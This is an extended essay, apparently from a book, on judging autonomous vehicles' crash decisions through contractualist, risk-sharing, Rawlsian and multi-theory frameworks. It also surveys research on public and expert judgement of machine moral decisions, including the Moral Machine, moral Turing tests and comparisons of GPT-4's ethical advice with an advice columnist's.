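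T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives the best-known account of what makes an act justifiable to everyone. In his view, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. One way to apply this is to measure each person's complaint against an option by how much another option would lower her risk, and to compare the complaints individually rather than add them up. The cyclist's complaint against braking is 8 percentage points, because the pavement option would lower her risk from 9 per cent to 1. The pedestrian's complaint against the pavement option is 7 points. The passenger and the cyclist each have a complaint of 5 points against the left swerve. The left swerve is the best option on this test because the strongest complaint against it is weaker than the strongest complaint against either of the others.

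But the cyclist's 8 points depend on the pavement being a real alternative. If the pedestrian could reasonably reject any rule that sends cars onto pavements, the cyclist can't complain that the taxi stayed off this one. Her complaint against braking then falls to 3 points, while the passenger's complaint against the left swerve is still 5, so braking is the better option. The judge must therefore decide which complaints are reasonable before subtracting.

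### The German rules

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced early official guidance in the form of twenty rules for the transport minister. Its members were lawyers, engineers, philosophers and industry representatives, and a former constitutional judge chaired it. Most of the rules concern prevention, data and responsibility. Under the rules, regulators should license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, and manufacturers should make the cars drive so defensively that dilemmas don't arise. An investigator applying these rules to the invented case would start with the taxi's speed round the bend.

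If harm is unavoidable, a car should damage property or hit an animal rather than injure a person. The commission had doubts even about this, because damaging property can cause an oil spill from a road tanker or a power cut across a city. It kept the rule because engineers can already apply it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases. The car may not choose between people by age, gender or physical or mental condition, the kind of features the public weighed in the Moral Machine, an online survey.

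The rule's ban on offsetting victims against one another seems to conflict with its statement that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The ban follows a 2006 judgment by Germany's constitutional court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, even by shooting down a hijacked airliner. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich, a member of the commission explains that programming is different because programmers write their rule before anyone knows who the victims will be, whereas the passengers on the plane are real people whom the authorities can identify.

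This answer is only partly convincing, since the taxi's cameras have a particular pedestrian in view when it mounts the pavement. The commission is more careful in its written reasoning. Like Menon and Alexander, it compares such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can name in advance, and it allows the programming only if it reduces every road user's risk equally. The pavement option fails that condition because, as a policy, it would cut injuries to cyclists from 90 to 10 in every 1,000 emergencies but raise injuries to pedestrians from 0 to 70. Somebody who cycles as often as she walks might accept that policy, but it would only increase the risk to somebody who never cycles.

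The commission adds that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. This also counts against steering onto the pavement, although the rule sets no threshold for when a risk becomes a sacrifice. The car doesn't have to put its passenger last either, because the commission would not require anyone to give up their life for others. Braking fits the rules best. The left swerve is probably permissible but not required, because a 6 per cent risk is far less than giving up one's life.

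The commission's members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them, and they asked for further study. They also doubted that any program could replace a responsible driver's judgement in a genuine dilemma. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. Courts reach that conclusion afterwards, when they know the details, and the commission saw no easy way to turn it into a general rule written in advance.

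The German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the commission's results, according to Traffic Technology Today. In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The Act gives human life the highest priority when a car has to choose between different kinds of harm, and it forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. It has no equivalent of the rule about uninvolved people, the rule that matters most in the invented case.

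### The European recommendations

An expert group advising the European Commission looked at patterns of injury instead of single emergencies. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), recommends that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. This standard is stricter than the draft British principles, under which vehicles should avoid only a "disproportionate" increase. It applies to every new model and update, so a company can't use a good average to justify a dangerous release. Cleaner air or lighter traffic can't justify extra injuries either.

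The group also wants automated vehicles to correct existing inequalities. For each type of road user, researchers would divide the share of harm by the share of time spent on the road. If cyclists accounted for 4 per cent of the hours and 12 per cent of the serious injuries, their ratio would be 3. If car occupants accounted for 80 per cent of the hours and 40 per cent of the injuries, theirs would be 0.5. Regulators could then require cars to slow down near cyclists and give them more room, even if that left less room for others, as long as total harm to those others did not rise. Bonnefon and colleagues deny that this values a cyclist's safety more highly than anyone else's, and see it as correcting an inequality that human drivers helped to create.

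The proposal has no separate rule for dilemmas. A car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash may be ethical if it results from a policy that distributes risk fairly across all its driving. This test is more useful to a regulator than to someone investigating a single collision, because a policy that distributes risk fairly overall could lead the taxi to choose any of its three options.

The recommendations are not binding, but the European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics or putting the lives of a car's occupants above those of people outside it. Engineers have also tried to write the group's idea of fair risk into a car's software.

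### A formula for sharing risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a program that generates many possible paths for a car and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. The program sorts the paths into four levels of validity, follows the top-scoring path in the best level available, and repeats the process at the next time step.

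Risk here is *p* × *H*, the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts other people's movements. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on speed, mass, the angle of the collision and the part of the vehicle hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients for harm to American crash data and deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car moving at 10 metres per second hits a 90-kilogram cyclist crossing its path at 5 metres per second. By their formula, the collision changes the cyclist's speed by about 10.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.6, so nearly all the harm falls on the cyclist. A path's risk for each person is the highest value of *p* × *H* along it.

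The program then calculates a cost for the path:

cost = *w*<sub>B</sub>*B* + *w*<sub>E</sub>*E* + *w*<sub>M</sub>*M* − *w*<sub>B</sub>*R*

*B* is the average risk per person, *E* is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and *M* depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. *R* is a discount for risks that people have brought on themselves, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, and it can never cancel a person's risk completely. The weights *w* set how much each principle counts. In ordinary driving the program also adds penalties for discomfort and lost time, but if no valid path exists, it scores paths on risk alone.

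In the invented emergency all the injuries are equally serious, so *M* is the same for every option. Leaving out the discount and giving *B* and *E* equal weight produces these costs, in percentage points:

| Option | Average risk (*B*) | Average difference (*E*) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 3.3 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Swerve left | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Mount the pavement | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The taxi would mount the pavement. Any positive weights for *B* and *E* would give the same result, because the pavement has the lowest average risk and no option has a smaller difference in risk. The equality principle works against the pedestrian in this formula. Braking scores badly partly because she faces no risk, which the formula counts as an inequality.

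The verdict can still change, because Geisslinger and colleagues also set a maximum acceptable risk, which a path may exceed only if the car has no alternative. With a maximum of 6.5 per cent, only the left swerve is acceptable. With a maximum of 8 per cent, the pavement is also acceptable and has the lower risk cost. With a maximum of 5 per cent, no option is acceptable, so the program chooses by risk alone and picks the pavement again. The choice of maximum can therefore determine who gets hurt. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the maximum and the weights to public agreement, and use equal weights only as an example.

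Geisslinger and colleagues tested their program in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish program that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, their program produced much lower risks for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one did, while raising the risks for the car's occupants by less. In the simulated crashes, however, total harm to people outside the car was similar under both programs, which they attributed to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

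The tests show that the formula can shift risk away from vulnerable people, but not that the resulting distribution of risk is fair. The other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, so the tests left out the discount for responsibility, which may be the hardest part to get right. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who runs into the road out of carelessness differs from one who is running for his life, and telling them apart would be very hard for a car.

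*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between minimising risk from different road users' points of view. The best option for the cyclist would be for the hypothetical taxi to mount the pavement, but any other option would be better for the pedestrian. Braking and mounting the pavement would be equally good for the passenger. Running the planner from each point of view would show a judge whose interests a choice had served, though the judge would still have to decide whose interests should have come first.

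### Agreements behind a veil

The philosopher John Rawls suggested that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing which position in society they would occupy. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), Derek Leben applies this idea to crashes. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then takes the action that a self-interested person would accept if she didn't know whether she would be a passenger or a pedestrian. Leben follows Rawls in assuming that she would be cautious, so the car picks the action whose lowest probability of survival is highest, a rule called maximin. If the rule is applied to serious injury instead of death, the lowest chances of escaping unhurt are 91 per cent for braking, 94 per cent for the left swerve and 93 per cent for the pavement, so the taxi should swerve left.

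Leben argues in *Ethics for Robots* that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested beings. Engineers should therefore work on that problem directly instead of copying human moral psychology, which evolved as a rough solution to it. This would at least keep people's inconsistent reactions to crashes out of a car's programming. But the approach depends entirely on whether self-interested people would choose maximin.

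Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects Leben's proposal, mainly because it gives too much weight to the person who is worst off. For example, a crash might involve eleven people. Under the first option, one person has a 20 per cent chance of survival and the other ten each have a 99 per cent chance. Under the second, that person has a 21 per cent chance and the other ten each have a 22 per cent chance. Maximin picks the second option because it gives the worst-off person one extra percentage point, although on average about one person would die under the first option and between eight and nine under the second.

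The economist John Harsanyi made an older objection to Rawls. Someone who doesn't know which of the eleven people she will be could reasonably assume an equal chance of being each of them. Her average chance of survival is then 92 per cent under the first option and 22 per cent under the second, so if she is self-interested, she would take the first. By the same reasoning, the invented taxi should steer onto the pavement, because that gives the lowest average risk. Rawls recommended caution for people who are choosing the basic institutions of a society and have no idea of their odds of ending up in each position. That situation is a poor model of a crash in which anyone can count the people. Not knowing who one will be makes a choice impartial, but it doesn't determine how cautious the choice should be.

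Contractualist ideas have since spread from crashes to AI systems in general. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), argue that it is not enough for a system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless. Neither standard specifies how a system should treat several people whose interests conflict, or gives those people a justification they could accept. The software agent may be doing just what its owner wants when it tells a hotel that the owner can pay only $90. Gabriel and Keeling would have the agent follow principles that come from a fair process that considers the hotel's claims as well as the owner's. People with different moral beliefs might accept such principles even if they could never agree on a moral theory.

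A taxi with a cyclist in its lane has no time for a fair process. *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine et al., 2025) proposes that systems approximate the agreement people would reach, using shortcuts that take less effort but are less accurate. In an emergency, a simple rule such as "stay off the pavement" could stand in for an agreement, while a company with months to plan could work out in detail what cyclists, passengers and pedestrians would accept. This approach is sensible, and it also lets a judge check the shortcuts, since a shortcut is justified only if it usually leads to the same decision as the full agreement would. To check this, somebody has to work out the full agreement in at least a sample of cases.

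### Computing several verdicts

A program can also apply several moral theories to the same decision and report each verdict separately. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) do this with three theories in *Embedded ethics*. Their utilitarian test favours a decision if both its good effects and its bad effects are preferable to those of the alternative. Their deontological test depends only on whether the decision is good, neutral or bad in itself. The third theory is the doctrine of double effect, which permits a decision if it is not bad in itself, its bad effects are not the means to its good ones, and its bad effects are proportionate to the good ones.

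One test case is a version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save five people is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. In the other, a military drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires at a supply shed near civilians. The drone can block the missile, which would destroy the drone and leave the factory exposed, or carry on and let the missile harm the civilians.

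| Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Do nothing on the bridge | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Block the missile | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Destroy the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on how the program compares effects |

Both decisions on the bridge fail the doctrine of double effect. Pushing the man fails because his death is the means of saving the others, and doing nothing fails because five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved. Using the drone to block the missile also fails, because the loss of the drone is the means of saving the civilians. This last result seems absurd, since the doctrine exists to stop anyone from using a person as a tool, and a drone is a tool. Bonnemains and colleagues raise the possibility that people should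 expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake.

The verdict in the last row is open because it depends on how the harm is compared with the good effects. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. Destroying the launcher therefore passes if the harm need only be proportionate to one good effect, but fails if it must be proportionate to every good effect. The stricter requirement makes an otherwise acceptable decision unacceptable because it has the small extra benefit of saving the drone, which is a good reason to reject that requirement.

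All the verdicts depend on what the designers entered, such as which effects count as bad and whether people rank above goods. Without that ranking, the utilitarian test gives no verdict on the drone. The program also treats every effect as certain, so it couldn't handle the taxi's percentages without changes. The doctrine of double effect is still useful in the taxi case. The pedestrian's injury would not be the means of saving the cyclist, since an empty pavement would have served just as well. The doctrine's ban on harmful means would therefore permit what a ban on shifting risk to uninvolved people forbids, so a company that claims to respect "moral prohibitions" should say which ones.

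When moral theories give conflicting verdicts, a system could rank the theories. *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) describes software agents that each have a set of moral values and rules, a set of ethical principles and an order of preference among the principles. An agent can use these to choose its own actions. It can also judge another agent's actions by substituting that agent's principles for its own. The order of the principles can determine which action a system chooses. If the taxi ranks the ban on shifting risk above minimising total harm, it brakes. If the order is reversed, it mounts the pavement, because that option has the lowest total harm and the ban would only be used to break a tie.

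In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) avoids choosing a moral theory by having an agent learn individual reasons from feedback on its conduct. The agent has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge, where people may be in its way or have fallen into dangerous water. If it ignores someone who is drowning, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds a rule that a person in the water creates a duty to rescue. It can learn in the same way not to push anyone off the bridge, and which duty comes first if it can't fulfil both. In simple simulations, a prototype learned such rules and followed them, although the moral judge was also a program.

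Bonnemains and colleagues start from whole moral theories and calculate what follows, while Dargasz's agent builds up a list of reasons from cases. The list is easier to inspect and correct than a formula, and no one has to agree on a moral theory first, but its quality depends on the feedback the agent gets. Dargasz writes that an agent which learned to put rescue first, and so pushed someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, would arguably be reasoning soundly, though the German commission would surely disagree. Dargasz also discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities, a serious limitation for a taxi that has to compare a 7 per cent risk with a 9 per cent one.

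### When the principles disagree

Dyoub and Lisi (2025) argue in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* that it is a mistake to build ethical AI by combining elements of utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, because the theories are incompatible and often give different answers to the same dilemma. That is a reasonable objection to mixing them in a single formula, but a judge can still apply each principle separately and see where the answers agree.

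Sometimes all the principles favour the same option. Suppose the taxi could have braked while easing slightly to the left, with risks of 1 per cent for the passenger, 5 per cent for the cyclist and nothing for the pedestrian. This option has the lowest total risk and the lowest maximum risk to any one person. It also endangers nobody uninvolved and leaves the cyclist with a weaker complaint than anyone has under the other options. The judge can call it a good decision without choosing between the principles. Most decisions on the road, such as stopping at a red light or slowing down near a school, are probably like this. Before accepting a company's claim that its car faced a dilemma, a judge should look for an option like this that the car missed.

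Other decisions fail every test. If the taxi had mounted the pavement without braking, the risks to the three people would have been 2, 3 and 9 per cent, each higher than if it had mounted the pavement under control. The judge can call that a bad decision without settling which moral theory is right.

Each of the taxi's three original options is best by at least one principle, but the judge should not count the principles as votes. The left swerve is best by both the worst-placed person's risk and the simplest version of justifiability, but both depend on comparing individuals, and someone could change the count by splitting another principle in two. The judge should instead call such a decision defensible, name the principle that supports it and say what it sacrificed. The judge should also consider the size of the differences between options. Braking has a higher total than the pavement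 by only one percentage point, which is less than the likely error in the estimates.

The judge should also ask whether the company committed to the principle before the crash. A company that can choose its principle afterwards could defend any of the three options, so its defence would be worthless. If it had published a rule against shifting danger to people on the pavement, and its cars had followed the rule even when it was inconvenient, braking would be defensible, and I think the most defensible of the three. The cyclist could still reasonably object that the rule left her with the highest risk.

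## Asking the public and experts to judge

The cyclist in the invented emergency might also ask who chose the rule that the taxi followed. Some people would say that a good decision by a machine is one that the public accepts, so the taxi's decision was good if nearly everyone approved of the rule. Researchers have spent about a decade collecting the opinions needed to apply this view. They have asked people whom a car should hit, how harshly they would judge a robot, and whether they prefer a language model's moral advice to a philosopher's.

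### The Moral Machine

The largest of these surveys is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Visitors saw a driverless car that couldn't stop and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in size, age, sex and fitness, and some included pets or people crossing illegally. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues analysed 40 million of these choices, made in ten languages and from 233 countries and territories. People generally chose to save humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

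Opinion also varied by country. Awad and colleagues sorted countries into three clusters, and the preference for saving the young was weaker in the cluster that includes Japan and China. A company that followed local opinion would have to program its cars to give an elderly person more priority in some countries than in others.

Forty million choices can't establish what the world thinks, because the people who made them had chosen to visit the site. A bigger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for self-selection. Coverage was also uneven, with only 130 of the 233 countries and territories supplying at least 100 responses, according to MIT News.

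The dilemmas are a worse problem. Like other trolley cases, they replace risks with certain deaths. Visitors also had to pick a group, so someone who thought that age shouldn't count had no way to say so. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating both groups equally, and most people chose it. The questionnaire probably created some of the apparent preference for the young. German lawmakers banned weighing lives by age despite that apparent preference.

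People's answers also depend on whether they imagine themselves as passengers. Three of Awad's co-authors, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, found in 2016 that most people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but didn't want to ride in one. Anyone who wants to define a good decision as one people approve of has to decide which of these two answers to use.

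### Different norms for robots and people

In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues tested a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes, and switching it onto a side track would save them but kill one person. Some participants read that a repairman had to decide whether to switch it, and others read that a repair robot did. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the repairman to sacrifice one person for four, and they blamed it more if it refused. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites two later studies in which people also found such sacrifices more acceptable from a robot.

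Approval doesn't settle whether a decision was good. People probably judge the man less harshly than the robot for leaving the switch alone because they sympathise with a man who can't bring himself to kill. That is a reason to blame him less, as with a startled driver, but it doesn't make his decision better than the robot's, since the same people would die in both cases.

A later study by Malle's group, from 2019, supports this reading. They described a choice between launching a missile strike that might kill a child and cancelling it, which might allow a terrorist attack. More than 80 per cent of those willing to judge the decision maker morally said it should launch the strike, whether it was a human pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone. Blame still differed, apparently because people pictured the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify what he did. Many participants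 wouldn't judge the machines morally. Only 72 per cent were comfortable judging the AI system this way, and 51 per cent the drone.

César Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to people and machines across dozens of scenarios in their 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines*. In one, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000. The decision-maker, either a politician or an algorithm, can save half the residents for certain or try to save everyone with a 50 per cent chance of success. Both plans save 5,000 people on average. When the gamble failed, participants judged the algorithm much more severely than the politician, whom they credited with trying to save everyone. Hidalgo and colleagues concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results.

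Investigators should expect outcome bias to be a particular problem when the decision maker is a machine. People polled after a crash would judge the crash rather than the decision that led to it. To learn what the public thinks of a car's decision, investigators should ask before the result is known and present the same odds that the car faced.

### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine could count as thinking if a questioner couldn't tell its written answers from a person's. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a moral version, in which the questioner asks only about morality. A machine might fail this test because its answers were better than a human's, so they also described a comparative test in which the judge picks the more moral set of answers. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

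Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object that imitation is the wrong basis for the test. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge, its reasoning could be poor, and the person it imitates may not behave well. They would instead have engineers design a system whose decisions explicitly follow stated norms and then verify that it obeys them. For the Waymo taxi that passed a school bus in Austin, checking the decision rule would have helped establish whether the car would drive off whenever a remote worker answered "No". A thoughtful paragraph about children's safety would not have helped with that, even if the car could have produced one.

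Their alternative is easier to apply to a program with written rules than to a trained network, which may not contain any norm that an engineer can identify. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), which defends the test, makes the more modest claim that passing is good enough evidence that a machine can act morally, though a machine that fails might still be able to. That is reasonable if the behaviour in the test resembles the behaviour that matters, but questioning a self-driving taxi about ethics doesn't show a judge how it drives.

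### Blind comparisons with people

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions of the test on GPT-4. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each of ten acts, from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. They then paired the best student answers with GPT-4's first answers. The final sample of 286 American adults compared each pair on ten qualities without being told that a machine had written any of the answers, and only seven guessed that one had.

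The median participant chose the computer's answer as more intelligent in three more pairs than the student's. The computer's answers led by one pair on both virtue and trustworthiness, and there was no clear difference in compassion. When Aharoni and colleagues then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, participants picked it out about 71 per cent of the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test even though it had passed the comparative one.

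This is weaker evidence about moral judgement than it looks. Almost everyone already thinks armed robbery is wrong, so participants were mostly rating how well an answer explained a verdict they already held. The computer's answers were also about a quarter longer, and 70 per cent of participants mentioned length as a difference. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that style explains the high ratings.

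In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues used harder questions and compared AI with a stronger human adviser. They took 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah advises readers, and asked 900 people to rate his advice and GPT-4o's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that the model's advice scored higher for moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, with no significant difference in nuance. In an earlier part of the study, 501 raters slightly preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary people.

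The raters were lay people, who might miss a flaw that a specialist would see. For this reason, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) also recruited MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used 20 columns published after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have learned Appiah's answers in training. They also gave it a sample of his writing to copy so that style would not decide the result. Participants who rated one piece of advice at a time found the model's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. Those who chose between the two preferred the model's advice in 57 per cent of cases.

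| Group | Share of choices that favoured GPT-4 | Clearly different from an even split? |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 59.6% | Yes |
| Academics and clergy | 55.5% | No |
| MBA students | 51.3% | No |

Only 11 experts made direct choices, and the margin of error for the share favouring the model runs from roughly 34 to 75 per cent. That range is too wide to conclude either that experts preferred GPT-4 or that they found it less convincing.

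Meincke and colleagues then tested whether a new sample of 642 people would accept the advice. Before seeing any, 72.6 per cent of participants said they would rather hear from a human expert than from ChatGPT. Among those who saw both pieces of advice with the sources labelled, 53.2 per cent preferred the human's, compared with 46.3 per cent of those who saw them without labels. Both groups read the same advice, so the labels alone raised the preference for the human's by about seven percentage points. A poll on whether people approve of machines' moral decisions will therefore partly measure their attitudes towards machines.

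### Persuasive answers

Those comparisons used models from 2023 and 2024, which companies have since replaced several times. Newer models probably write at least as well, but high ratings for them would be harder to interpret, because newer evidence suggests that models have become extremely good at persuading people.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with lay people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The AI systems persuaded people more reliably than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm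 at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match the AI when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length. More relevant facts are a good reason to change one's mind, so this doesn't make the persuasion dishonest. An answer that mentions a consideration everyone else missed may deserve its high score. But a rater who sees only the finished answer can't easily tell whether the system had good reasons or was good at finding things to say.

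Researchers could test whether raters are judging a decision or just the argument for it by having the system defend both sides. Suppose it recommends that a daughter tell her mother about a diagnosis, and raters approve. The researchers then ask the same system for its best case for keeping quiet and show it to a new group. If that group approves of silence just as strongly, the ratings reflect how well the system argues. If approval is much lower, the raters are responding at least partly to the decision itself.

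There is already evidence that a model can get good ratings and still make erratic decisions. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes tests in which language models favoured doing nothing even more than people do. Unlike the people, the models were also biased in how they answered yes-or-no questions. A model with a bias towards "no" might tell the daughter not to speak if she asks "Should I tell her?" and not to stay silent if she asks "Should I keep it from her?" Each answer could read well, so someone who rated only one of them wouldn't discover the problem.

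### The British workshops

Surveys collect quick reactions, and on road safety those reactions are poorly informed. According to *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, by the research company DG Cities, 92 per cent of people guessed too low when asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, less than half the official figure. Deliberative research is meant to correct this by giving people information, access to an expert and time to argue before they answer.

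The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops on whether a self-driving vehicle should match a "careful and competent" driver. DG Cities and its partners held one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle in rural Norfolk. The 84 participants discussed casualty figures, questioned an expert, sorted driving scenarios and ranked the kinds of evidence that would convince them.

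Before the discussion, 37.9 per cent of 87 respondents called "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark, and afterwards 72.6 per cent of 84 did. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure. The share who agreed that the standard could apply to both human drivers and machines rose from about 55 to 89 per cent. These figures show that discussion can change minds, but the sample wasn't representative of the country, so they can't predict how the public as a whole would vote.

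Many participants first took "careful and competent" to describe an ordinary driver, and support for the standard grew after the facilitators showed them a chart that placed such driving well above the average. The final report describes it as the standard of "the very best drivers". But the law expects careful and competent driving from every driver. If ministers apply the legal meaning, they can't claim that the workshops approved it, because the participants agreed to a more demanding standard.

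Even at the end, the participants didn't agree on how high the standard was. In one group, some people equated it with the top 5 per cent of drivers, while another thought half of all drivers met it. Most drivers believed that the majority of motorists were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. The two groups had different experiences, since someone who crosses roads on foot sees more of what drivers do to pedestrians. A panel of only motorists would have judged drivers more favourably.

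When participants discussed particular incidents, they rarely accepted mitigating circumstances and usually said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the collision. This could be outcome bias, since they knew that the scenario ended in a collision. But they may have been right that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier. The research doesn't show which explanation is correct, and hiding the endings from half the groups would have helped.

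Some of the participants' arguments were as good as those in the professional literature. A non-driver in Leicester thought machines should get some of the leniency people get, because nobody would ban all drivers after one accident. Participants in Norfolk replied, in effect, that we expect automated systems to do better than surgeons rather than repeat their errors. Others worried that companies would keep standards high until the public was "hooked" and then let them slip.

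Participants largely agreed on who should decide, and none wanted manufacturers to set the standard or assess themselves. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety results, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Participants also wanted concrete, measurable criteria, which the government's draft principles don't yet supply.

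### Approval and consent

The argument against treating approval as the test of a good decision is that people approve of a decision because they think it is right. If their approval made it right, they would have nothing to think about, and a majority could never be mistaken. But the Norfolk participants who changed their minds after seeing the casualty figures believed they had corrected an error.

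*Discerning What Matters* (2025) makes a similar point about machines that learn to predict people's moral opinions. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematics questions would repeat their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so it would not be a good mathematician. A car that perfectly predicted public opinion would likewise tend to forget cyclists, as the public does.

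Approval can still be evidence that a decision was good. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority is when each person judges independently. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. The calculation doesn't hold if everyone relies on the same misleading chart, because they then tend to make the same mistake. So the size of a majority adds much to the evidence only when its members are informed and think for themselves.

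Rahwan gives a different reason for asking the public. Engineers speak of keeping a "human in the loop" when an operator watches a machine and corrects it. Rahwan argues that a system which affects a whole society needs "society in the loop", meaning that the people it affects have to agree on how to trade safety against speed, or one group's risk against another's, and be able to check that the system follows their agreement. He compares this to a social contract. The pedestrian in the invented emergency bears some of the driverless taxi's risk, although she never bought the taxi or accepted its terms of service. If a company alone decides how much risk she should bear, it exercises a power over her that nobody gave it.

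This argument shows that the company needs permission, but permission doesn't make a rule right. Suppose parliament votes, after a proper debate, to let cars mount pavements whenever that lowers the total risk. A taxi that does so has followed a legitimate rule, but the pedestrian can still argue that the rule is wrong and campaign to change it. If a company instead secretly programs its cars never to mount pavements, the rule may be right, but the pedestrian had no say in it and has no assurance that the company will keep it. A judge should therefore report separately whether a decision followed the standard that society adopted and whether that standard was good.

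Consent also has limits. A majority who drive could agree to shift risk onto cyclists, and calling this a contract wouldn't make it fair to them. Constitutional rights exist partly to prevent such bargains. Germany's highest court, for example, refused to let the state shoot down hijacked airliners.

### Who should set the standard

Surveys are good at revealing disagreement. A transport ministry could survey 5,000 people to find out whether cyclists and motorists accept the same passing distance, and get a useful answer within a month. But respondents answer the question they are given, using whatever they know, and they have no responsibility for the result.

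Panels gather fewer opinions, but people give better reasons for them. The British workshops gave each group a single session. In an earlier exercise, described in Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, more than 150 people in five places each attended three workshops in late 2018. More time lets people find problems that the organisers overlooked, but the organisers still choose the experts, the scenarios and the charts. A panel's conclusions deserve more weight if people who disagree about the policy helped to prepare the material.

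Expert commissions can do detailed work that neither a survey nor a panel can, such as checking whether twenty rules contradict one another. They are less able to settle moral disputes, because experts disagree too. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, she rated how strongly every possible response served or violated four duties, such as respect for a patient's autonomy, and said which response was right. The program then found a rule that fitted her judgments. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its advice only estimated what that one ethicist would say.

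A hospital could try to solve this by choosing the best ethicist, but it would then have to show both that her judgements were well founded and that she was entitled to have them applied to patients who reject them. The same paper treats these as separate challenges. A commission faces both on a larger scale. Germany's ethics commission could give reasons for its rules on driverless cars, but it took legislation to make any of them binding.

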